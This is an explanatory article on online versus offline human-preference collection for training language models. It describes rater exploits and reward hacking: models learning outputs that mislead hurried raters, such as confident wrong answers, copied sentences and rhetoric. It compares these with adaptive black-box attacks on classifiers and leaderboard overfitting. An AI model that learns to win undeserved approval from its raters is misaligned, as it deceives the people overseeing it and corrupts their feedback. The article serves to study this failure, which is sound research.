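# Online versus offline preference collection and the discovery of rater exploits

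## What are online and offline preference collection, and what is a rater exploit?

Developers usually train a chatbot's language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the second, people compare the model's outputs and choose the ones they prefer, and further training makes similar outputs more likely. The standard method for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters are the people who compare the outputs, either paid labelers or users who click on the answer they prefer.

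In offline collection, developers gather all of these judgments before training starts. In online collection, raters keep judging the current model's outputs during training, and the new labels feed back into it. Most research on this choice is about cost and quality, but raters also make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them. A rater exploit is a kind of output that raters approve even though it fails the standard they were supposed to apply, such as a confident wrong answer that a hurried rater accepts. Researchers who study adversarial attacks have found that an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers usually needs far fewer queries. A model trained with online collection may resemble such an attacker, but how closely depends on how training uses the labels.

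### How RLHF works

The usual pipeline goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Today it normally starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which developers have already fine-tuned on example answers.

**Sampling and labeling.** The model produces two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, for a prompt $x$. A rater reads both and picks the better one. The two outputs together with the label make a preference pair. Developers ask for comparisons rather than marks because, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials, people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores. (Their own raters chose among four outputs at a time, which spread the cost of reading the prompt.)

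**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model is a model that learns from these labels to predict which outputs raters will prefer. It assigns each output a single number, $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

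If two outputs have equal rewards, the formula predicts an even split. A lead of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. In practice the reward model is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the labels in the dataset $D$ as probable as possible, which means minimizing

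$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the output that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. The formula is silent on why a rater preferred the winner. If raters systematically favor long answers, or confident ones, length and confidence become part of the reward.

**Optimizing.** The language model, now written $\pi_\theta$, then trains to produce outputs with high predicted reward:

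$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The model samples an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, this loop used two million sampled outputs, while human raters supplied at most 60,000 comparisons per task. The reward model therefore scored far more outputs than the raters did.

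The last term in the objective is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. The constant $\beta$ sets its strength. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It discourages the model from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model was fitted. The penalty depends only on how far the model has moved, so it is the same for a shift toward outputs that fool people as for an equally large shift toward better ones.

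### Direct preference optimization

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both steps with a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, one can write down the model that maximizes the objective above exactly:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

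The optimal model is the reference model with an exponential boost for high-reward outputs. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which nobody can compute, but it is the same for both members of a pair. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences, and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss for the language model itself. Let $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ measure how much likelier the current model makes an output than the reference model does. Then the loss is

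$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model also serves as its own implicit reward model. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly.

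The subscript $(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D$ means that every prompt and output in the loss comes from the dataset. Computing the loss requires the probabilities that the current model and the reference model assign to two existing texts. The current model generates nothing, so neither a person nor a reward model judges any new output. Training also changes the probabilities of other outputs, because they all depend on the same parameters, but there are no labels to show whether those changes are improvements.

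### Reward-model errors and rater exploits

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that people often conflate when they discuss "reward hacking". The first is what the developers want, such as a correct answer, which untimed experts could establish at great expense. The second is what ordinary raters approve of when time is short. The third is the automatic score that training maximizes, usually the output of a reward model. Any two of these can diverge.

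A reward-model error is a high score for an output that the raters themselves would reject. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced one by training several models to summarize Reddit posts against an early version of their reward model, weakening the KL penalty step by step. Raters liked the summaries better under light optimization but less under heavier optimization, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preference. This is overoptimization, in which predicted reward keeps rising while real quality falls. For a post about a broken fridge, the over-trained model wrote a summary that kept the gist but was clearly bad writing, beginning "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ending in "pls halp".

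In a rater exploit, the human rater is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues also trained summarizers, and these copied whole sentences from the source, skipping irrelevant material at the start. Raters preferred the copies even to human-written summaries. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the researchers suspected that some raters checked for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. A copied sentence passes that check whether or not it belongs in a summary. This is not a clear-cut example, because the instructions were partly to blame and the researchers say only that the models "may be" exploiting the heuristic. Still, Stiennon and colleagues redesigned their labeling in response.

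This distinction is central to comparing online and offline collection, because a new label can either correct a mistake or reinforce it. When raters see the garbled fridge summary, they reject it, which gives the reward model a counterexample, and its next version should score such text lower. But raters approve of a copied sentence, so labeling it confirms the mistake and further trains the summarizer to copy. Ziegler and colleagues were collecting labels online when their summarizers learned to copy.

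Rater exploits are also harder to notice than reward-model errors. A developer can catch a reward-model error by asking the raters, but asking the same raters cannot reveal a rater exploit. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who trained it. Finding a rater exploit takes someone with more time, more expertise or an answer key.

Wen and colleagues argue on similar grounds that exploiting the reward model does less harm than exploiting raters, since people can refuse an output they recognize as bad. They add that exploiting the reward model is also easier, because the model trains directly on the reward model's score and never on the raters' verdicts. It can therefore learn to fool people only through tricks that work on both the reward model and humans. This second argument assumes that no new human verdicts arrive during training. Online collection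 adds new verdicts during training, which is a reason to suspect that it makes rater exploits easier to learn.

A reward model learns from raters, so it can inherit their weaknesses. If rhetoric misleads raters, an accurate reward model will give rhetoric a high score. This is a rater exploit rather than a reward-model error in the sense used here, because the score correctly predicts the raters' judgments. The exploit reaches the language model through the reward model, and a fixed dataset can transmit it as well as a live rater can.

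### Five regimes

Training adapts to a reward model if the reward model's scores for the latest outputs can change what the model being trained produces next. It adapts to human raters if their judgments of those outputs can have that effect. A model may learn a great deal from raters' past labels without adapting to the raters in this sense.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares four arrangements, using up to 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, in batches of 64. In the offline version, the initial model writes all the outputs, a reward model trains on all the labels, and then the language model trains. In the "periodic" version, a new model starts writing the outputs after every 400 batches, or about 25,000 labels, so a full run has roughly eight rounds. Each round retrains the reward model and the language model from their starting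 points on all the data gathered so far.

Their online version adjusts both models after each batch. For every prompt, the current model writes sixteen responses, and the rater compares two drawn at random. The last version instead uses a running estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses the rater compares. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proposes a related rule that aims queries at the uncertain reward differences that matter most for improving the model.

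With DPO on a fixed dataset added, this makes five regimes.

| Regime | What happens during training | Training adapts to |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | The model fits old labels on outputs that already exist | Neither |
| Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model | The current model writes outputs, and a reward model that no longer changes scores them | The reward model |
| Batched collection | Raters judge a large set of outputs, training runs, and raters then judge outputs of the new model | The reward model within a round, the raters between rounds |
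| Continuous online collection | Labels on current outputs arrive throughout, and the reward model changes with them | Both, with only a short delay for the raters |
| Online collection with queries chosen for their information | As in continuous collection, but an estimate of uncertainty selects what raters compare | Both, with deliberate choice of queries |

Where training uses no separate reward model, the last three rows adapt to the raters alone.

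The rows differ by degree. Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels continuously and paused training whenever raters fell behind schedule, but they refitted the reward model only 19 times after the initial fit. Their method therefore falls between the periodic version, with eight rounds, and the continuous one, with roughly 3,000 updates. They treat the offline case as the limit in which all the labels are collected first.

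Queries become adaptive well before the bottom row. From the second round on, raters judge outputs of a model shaped by earlier labels, so their earlier judgments affect what they see. In the bottom row, queries are also chosen deliberately, to learn the raters' preferences efficiently. No one in these papers selects queries to find where raters go wrong, so any exploit the search turns up is a by-product.

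One difficulty with offline collection is coverage, or how well the dataset represents the outputs a trained model might produce. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a fixed dataset has to be diverse and informative from the start, so exploration becomes a problem for the people who assemble the data.

### The algorithm does not fix the regime

DPO can use pairs collected online or offline, though people tend to treat "DPO" and "offline" as synonyms because Rafailov and colleagues presented the method with a fixed dataset. The loss needs labeled pairs, but they can come from any source, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts among the method's advantages. A different model may have written the pairs years ago, or the current model may have written them a minute ago.

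In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze the second possibility. In each round, the current model writes two outputs per prompt, a judge labels them, and an ordinary DPO update on those pairs produces the next model, so DPO is used here with batched collection. If the judge is a person, training adapts to raters. Often the judge is another language model because human labels are prohibitively expensive, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

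Reinforcement learning can also be offline with respect to human labels. If the reward model is frozen, the language model trains on its own new outputs, but people don't rate them. So we can't infer much from "used DPO" or "used RLHF" about whether people rated the model's outputs as it changed. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the training objective and the source of the responses as independent settings.

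### What papers mean by "online"

Some papers call a method "online" if the model trains on its own samples, even when the method collects no new human labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss for both methods and changes only where the responses come from. The offline model trains on responses in a fixed dataset. The online model trains on responses it has just written, ranked by a preference model that was trained on the same dataset, so neither method uses new human labels. In the table above, this "online" method belongs with the frozen reward model. Sun and colleagues use the word in the same way, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) calls the original RLHF online because it trains on the model's own samples.

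Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, used "online" to mean collecting new human labels, and Li and Yan define online RLHF as RLHF that collects new preference data adaptively. A finding that "online beats offline" in Tang and colleagues' sense is about getting more out of existing labels, so it gives no direct evidence about what happens when raters keep answering.

Papers differ on whether to call batched collection online or offline. Kim and colleagues note that methods which gather data in batches are, strictly speaking, only "partially online". Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to raters and retraining on everything collected so far, which they describe as moving "entirely to the offline setting". "Offline" here does not mean a fixed dataset, since their raters judged outputs of models shaped by earlier labels.

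The related term "on-policy" means that the outputs come from the model being trained. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, using on-policy or off-policy for the source of the outputs and online or offline for whether new interaction continues. This distinction is more useful for discussing rater exploits, because a model can train on-policy for weeks without any new human judgments.

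Even when a paper collects fresh labels, the rater may not be a person. Asghari and colleagues simulate their raters with a reward model that Google built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and they use the same simulator to decide which trained model is best. Sun and colleagues likewise use a large reward model as their "Ground-Truth Judge". Such a gold judge stands in for human raters and is correct by definition. This design is cheap, gives clean comparisons and shows reward-model errors clearly, but it cannot reveal rater exploits. If the gold judge has learned from human feedback to favor confident nonsense, a model that learns to produce it is counted as a success.

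## Why do adaptive queries make an attack stronger?

Anyone who probes a system by sending it inputs and reading its answers can plan all the inputs beforehand, or choose each one after seeing how the system answered the last. Write $q_i$ for the $i$-th query and $a_i$ for its answer. An adaptive strategy is a rule of the form

$$q_i = A(q_1, a_1, \dots, q_{i-1}, a_{i-1})$$

A non-adaptive strategy doesn't use the answers to choose its queries, so the whole list is fixed before the first answer arrives. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) makes the same distinction for attacks on classifiers. Its non-adaptive adversary looks at the inputs it wants to attack and chooses all its query points before querying the classifier.

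An adaptive attacker can always ignore the answers, so adaptivity never makes an attack worse. How much it helps varies enormously by problem.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose a hidden number between 0 and 1 separates "no" from "yes", and a query at any point reveals which side that point is on. The number might be the answer length, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, at which a hurried rater stops checking. The task is to find which of 1,024 equal intervals contains the number.

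An adaptive searcher queries 1/2, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Ten answers are enough to identify one of 1,024 cells, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A searcher who must fix every query in advance needs to query all 1,023 boundaries between cells. If the searcher skips one, the other queries can't distinguish the two cells on either side of it.

Each answer gives the searcher more information when the queries are adaptive. Ten adaptive answers have 1,024 possible sequences, each of which identifies a different cell. Answers to $m$ fixed queries always form a run of "no" followed by a run of "yes", so only $m+1$ patterns are possible, and most of the answers can be predicted from the others.

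Real raters make mistakes. Suppose that each answer is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the rest. It then carries only $1 - H(p)$ bits of information, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. For $p = 0.1$ this is about 0.53 bits. *Noisy Search with Comparative Feedback* (2012) gives a lower bound of roughly $\log_2 K / (1 - H(p))$ queries for finding one of $K$ cells, which comes to 19 for the 1,024 cells here. Being confident of the result costs a little more. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, show that a searcher who accepts a failure probability of $\delta$ must also spend about

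$$\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

queries on the two edges of the right cell. For $\delta = 0.01$ that adds five, for a total of about 24. If raters err three times in ten, the total rises to around 110. (These formulas are exact only for very large $K$, so the figures are approximate.)

Noise also increases the number of queries the fixed plan needs. With $p = 0.1$, asking each of the 1,023 questions seven times, for a total of 7,161 queries, locates the cell with better than 99% confidence. Noise therefore widens the adaptive searcher's advantage here from about a hundredfold to about three hundredfold, because the fixed plan has to repeat every question while the adaptive searcher repeats only those near the boundary.

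Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove how such counts grow with $K$ for several tasks in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*. The table gives the results for three of these tasks when the error rate and confidence level are constant.

| Task | Adaptive queries | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|
| Place a new item in an ordered list of $K$ | $\log K$ | $K$ |
| Find the best of $K$ items from pairwise comparisons | $K$ | Between $K^2$ and $K^2 \log K$ |
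| Decide whether any of $K$ yes/no items is a "yes" | $K$ | $K \log K$ |

Finding the best item is the task closest to preference collection. A fixed plan has to cover every pair, because it must include the comparison between the two best items and nobody knows beforehand which two those are. Adaptivity helps little when the task is to check whether any of $K$ unrelated items is a "yes", because the answer about one item doesn't help choose the next query. Without noise, fixed and adaptive plans both need $K$ queries, and with noise adaptivity saves only a logarithmic factor.

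### The hidden vector

The gap between adaptive and non-adaptive queries can also be absolute. *Linear Bandit Algorithms with Sublinear Time Complexity* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes a black box that holds a random unit vector $p$ in ten dimensions. An agent may send the box 11 unit vectors $q$, and for each one the box returns the inner product $\langle q, p \rangle$. The agent wins if one of its queries is $p$.

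An adaptive agent always wins. It queries the ten coordinate directions to learn the coordinates of $p$, then sends $p$ as its eleventh query. Each of a non-adaptive agent's eleven queries is a guess at one point on a continuous sphere, so the probability that any of them hits $p$ is zero.

But the non-adaptive agent can ask about the same ten directions, and it learns $p$ just as exactly. It loses only because it must send $p$ as one of its 11 queries, and it has none left by the time it knows $p$. If the game allowed the agent to act on $p$ after the last answer, both agents would win. This matters for offline collection, where the model keeps producing outputs long after labeling ends. A fixed dataset might contain no example of a rater exploit and still hold enough information for a model to work one out.

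### Attacks on image classifiers

Researchers have studied query attacks most closely on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but the classifier labels it wrongly. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate which pixels to change, while a black-box attacker can only send images and read the classifier's output.

One way round this is to build a substitute. The attacker trains a model of their own on the target's answers, computes adversarial examples for that model, and hopes that they also fool the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a classifier of handwritten digits that a company called MetaMind hosted online. They started from 150 digit images, asked MetaMind's classifier to label them, and trained a substitute. They then moved each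 image a small step in the direction in which the substitute's output changed fastest, had the classifier label the new images, and retrained. The formula for a new query was

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big)$$

where $\tilde O(x)$ is the target's label for $x$, $J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]$ is the slope of the substitute's output for that label, and $\lambda$ sets the step size. Each new query therefore depends on earlier answers. Over six rounds the substitute's accuracy rose from 25% to 81%, and MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84% of the adversarial examples that Papernot and colleagues built with it. In a second run they began with 100 digits they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad. The substitute reached only 67% accuracy after 6,400 labels, but 79% of its adversarial examples still worked.

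When Papernot and colleagues queried with random noise images instead, the substitute failed to learn. This is only weak evidence that adaptivity helps, because the noise images differed from the adaptive queries in two ways: they were chosen without using earlier answers, and they looked nothing like digits. The researchers attribute the failure to the second difference. A fairer comparison would use 6,400 real digits chosen in advance. Papernot and colleagues also found no strong link between a substitute's accuracy and how well its adversarial examples transferred, so a rise in accuracy from 25% to 81% doesn't necessarily mean an equally large rise in attack success.

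The number of images doubles each round, so the attack soon needs many queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to reduce them by extending only a random sample of $\kappa$ images per round after the first $\sigma$ rounds. This cuts the queries over $\rho$ rounds from $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ to $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$. Starting from 100 images, with $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds would take 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

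Other attacks search on the target directly, without a substitute. How well this works depends on what feedback the target gives. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked a standard classifier of everyday photographs under three levels of feedback. Each attack had to make the classifier give a specific wrong label, chosen at random, without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range.

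| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for the classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

All three attacks are adaptive, so the table measures the value of richer answers but doesn't isolate the value of adaptivity. An attack that sees only labels needs more than 200 times as many queries as one that sees probabilities. With labels only, Ilyas and colleagues had to construct a score by repeatedly adding random noise to an image and counting how often the classifier still returned the target label. An image deep inside the target region keeps that label under more noise than one near the edge. A rater's verdict is also a bare label, and averaging many verdicts similarly produces an approval rate.

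Later attacks use labels more efficiently. The Boundary Attack begins with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it toward the original in small random steps, undoing any step that restores the correct label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) replaces much of this random search with calculation. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attack adds noise to the original image until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the two images to find the point where the label flips. This is the threshold problem again, along a line between two images. At the boundary, the attack tries small random changes, records which ones alter the label, and combines them into an estimate of the best direction. It then takes a step in that direction and repeats the process. Chen and colleagues report that it needs significantly fewer queries than several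 earlier label-only attacks.

### The likeness to policy gradients

When Ilyas and colleagues can see scores, their attack uses natural evolution strategies, a method that estimates a slope from function values alone. The estimate has the same form as the update that reinforcement learning applies to a language model.

Let $\pi_\mu(z)$ be a probability distribution over inputs $z$, with adjustable parameters $\mu$, and let $F(z)$ be the score that the target returns. The attacker wants to change $\mu$ so that the average score rises:

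$$\nabla_\mu\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\mu}[F(z)] = \int F(z)\, \nabla_\mu \pi_\mu(z)\, dz = \int F(z)\, \pi_\mu(z)\, \nabla_\mu \log \pi_\mu(z)\, dz = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\mu}\big[F(z)\, \nabla_\mu \log \pi_\mu(z)\big]$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The slope of $F$ appears nowhere, so the attacker doesn't need to see inside the target. In the image attack, $\mu$ is the current image and each query adds random noise to it, $z_i = \mu + \sigma \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The estimate then becomes

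$$\frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\mu + \sigma \delta_i)\, \delta_i$$

which moves the image toward the noise patterns that scored well.

Now replace the noisy image $z$ with a sampled output $y$, the distribution $\pi_\mu$ with the language model $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the classifier's score with the predicted reward. The result is the basic policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

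Adding the KL penalty changes the score to $r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ but doesn't change the form of the calculation. Training by reinforcement learning is thus a score-based query search against whatever supplies the score. Neither calculation checks whether a high score is deserved.

Training differs from the image attack in two ways. The attack adjusts a single image, whereas training adjusts parameters shared by every prompt, so a trick that works on one prompt can spread to others. Also, in ordinary RLHF, the reward model answers nearly all of the queries. The analogy to an attack is therefore close for the reward model but looser for the raters, who give fewer judgments and usually influence training through the reward model.

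### Overfitting a leaderboard

Adaptive queries can mislead even an unbiased grader if it grades from a limited sample. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this in machine-learning competitions like those the company Kaggle runs. Competitors can repeatedly submit predicted labels for a set of test items, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission matches $n$ hidden labels. Overfitting here means that a submission scores better on the leaderboard than it would on fresh items.

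Suppose a competitor prepares $k$ submissions in advance. For any one of them, the chance that its score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Adding up these chances for all $k$ gives

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\, e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

so the largest error grows only like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. This argument breaks down once a submission depends on earlier scores, because those scores carry information about the very labels that will grade it. The error can then grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. For $n = 10{,}000$ hidden labels and $k = 100$ submissions, the two rates are

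$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.021 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{100}{10{,}000}} = 0.10$$

or about 2 percentage points against 10.

Blum and Hardt reach the higher rate with a simple attack. The competitor submits $k$ lists of random yes/no guesses, keeps those that did at least as well as chance, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. On average, the surviving lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list scores above chance on the leaderboard but is no better than random guessing on other data.

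Both rates leave out constant factors, which matter at this size. With 100 random lists and 10,000 labels, the vote should beat chance by roughly 2.3 points, while the luckiest single list beats chance by about 1.3, so the advantage of adapting is modest. With 1,000 lists the figures are about 7 and 1.6, because the advantage grows with the number of submissions.

The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's defense. It keeps a record of the best error rate so far, and handles each new submission as follows:

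- If the new error rate beats the record by more than a set margin $\eta$, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, and it becomes the new record.
- Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old record again.

Most submissions then reveal almost nothing. The record can improve at most about $1/\eta$ times, so there are few enough possible histories for the adding-up argument to work again, even against a competitor who adapts at every step. The guaranteed error is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. For 100 submissions and 10,000 labels this is 0.11, no better than the 0.10 above. For 10,000 submissions it is only 0.12, whereas $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 1.

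In a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the voting attack inflated scores badly under Kaggle's rules but barely moved them under a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels the Ladder needs for this protection grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor has.

Real competitors overfit much less than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt reran a photo-quality contest with 1,785 usable submissions from some 200 teams and found little overfitting, although every team could adapt its submissions to earlier scores. They suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check for a clear improvement are in effect following the Ladder algorithm.

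The leaderboard resembles a frozen reward model more than a group of raters. Its errors come from chance in one sample, so new hidden labels would expose them, whereas a rater exploit would still work on new labels from the same raters. The result is still relevant to offline collection because it shows that a search can adapt to a fixed set of labels and overfit them without any new labels.

### When adaptivity adds little

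Much of the benefit comes from the first few rounds. In the threshold problem, a searcher with two rounds can ask 31 evenly spaced questions, use the answers to find the right stretch of 32 cells, and ask 31 more inside it, for a total of 62 queries. Choosing every question in advance takes 1,023 queries, while choosing each one after seeing the previous answer takes 10. Five rounds of three questions take 15 queries in total.

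Bandit problems show the same pattern. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, and its regret is the total payoff it loses by not always choosing the best one. In the batched version, the learner sees results only at the end of each of $M$ batches. After $t$ trials it can tell options apart to within about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so it loses at most about that much per trial in the next batch. If the batches end at times $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_M = T$, the first costs up to $t_1$ and batch $j$ up to $t_j/\sqrt{t_{j-1}}$. Choosing the times so that every batch costs the same gives a regret of order

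$$T^{\,1/(2 - 2^{1-M})}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million trials this is 1,000,000 with one batch, 10,000 with two, about 2,700 with three and about 1,600 with four. A learner that sees every result at once can do no better than about 1,000.

Voting on a leaderboard needs even less adaptation, since the competitor submits all the random lists before looking at any score, and only the final submission depends on the scores. Batched collection with eight rounds, as in Asghari and colleagues' "periodic" version, could therefore give an adaptive search most of the benefit of continuous collection, if each round is large and varied enough to learn from. Raters can't judge a kind of output that the current model never produces, however large the batch.

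An attacker who can build a close enough substitute for the classifier needs almost no queries. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many queries an attacker needs to do at least half the damage that full knowledge of the classifier would allow. Their attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm but not the training data. If the attacker also had the data, and the algorithm involved no randomness, the attacker could rebuild the classifier without any queries. By contrast, some classifiers take many queries to attack. For one that copies the label of the nearest training example, they prove that in a simple setting the number of queries needed is proportional to the size of the training set, because what an attacker learns about one region is of little use in another.

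Sometimes the structure of the problem removes the need for adaptive queries, as a substitute can. Ashtiani and colleagues describe a classifier that divides a plane with a straight line, where the attacker may move a point anywhere within a small diamond around it. If any point in the diamond has a different label from the center, then so does one of the corners. Five fixed queries, at the center and the four corners, are therefore enough to determine whether the attacker can change the label, and adaptivity would add nothing important.

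A reward model is a substitute for the raters, and the more accurately it reproduces their blind spots, the less fresh labels speed up the search for those blind spots. Much of the case for or against offline collection therefore depends on how well exploits transfer from a reward model to people, which is an empirical question.

### What must hold for raters

The theory applies to human raters only if their judgments of new outputs influence what the model produces next, so it does not apply without some form of online collection.

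For adaptivity to help, the verdicts must also guide the choice of the next query. Binary search works because each answer rules out half of what remains, and the image attacks work because small changes to an image shift the score. Similarly, if slightly more overconfident outputs win slightly more approval, training can reinforce overconfidence step by step. If an exploit works only in one exact form and near misses fail, the search is closer to finding a single "yes" among unrelated items, where adaptivity barely helps.

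Random mistakes by raters increase the number of queries a search needs, but the search keeps its advantage over a fixed plan. This calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent and that the error rate is constant. Errors that raters share do not average out, and a search for approval will find them as readily as it finds real quality. If raters learn to recognize a trick after seeing it several times, their earlier answers become a less reliable guide to what they will approve.

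Query counts from image attacks don't apply to preference collection. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million labels to fool a classifier about one photograph, far more than the 60,000 comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues collected for a whole task. But the image attack had to produce one specific wrong label with a nearly invisible change, while a language model can change every word of its answer and succeeds if it wins any undeserved approval.

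Online training differs from an attack because it optimizes for approval rather than searching for errors. It collects judgments on outputs that are already expected to do well, so the model drifts toward an exploit only if the exploit earns more approval than the honest alternatives it also samples. Where checking is easy and raters are careful, honest improvements may earn more approval, and the same adaptive search then makes the model better.

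## How quickly can repeated sampling find and spread a rare exploit?

A rare exploit has to appear among the sampled outputs before online collection can make it common. It can take a long time to appear, but may then spread in only a few rounds.

### An illustrative model

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's outputs contain a particular exploit, and that raters prefer such an output to an ordinary one 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, odds of three to one mean a reward gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The best model under a KL penalty boosts each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so training changes the exploit's share from $p$ to $p'$ according to

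$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{(\ln 3)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds by $3^2 = 9$. If developers then use the trained model as the reference for the next round, that round multiplies the odds by 9 again. Over four rounds, the share rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, 7.5%, 42% and 87%.

Suppose also that raters compare 1,000 pairs per round, with both outputs drawn from the current model. Only a pair with one exploit and one ordinary output provides information about the gap between the two.

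| Round | Exploit share during labeling | Exploit outputs among 2,000 | Pairs that reveal the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 150 | 139 |
| 4 | 42% | 844 | 488 |

Over the four rounds of online collection, raters see about 1,014 exploit outputs. With offline collection, where developers draw all 4,000 pairs from the starting model, raters would have seen about 8. Most of this difference comes from the exploit spreading, since 844 of the examples arrive in the last round, when the exploit already makes up 42% of outputs. After two rounds, raters have seen 20 exploit outputs online, compared with 4 offline.

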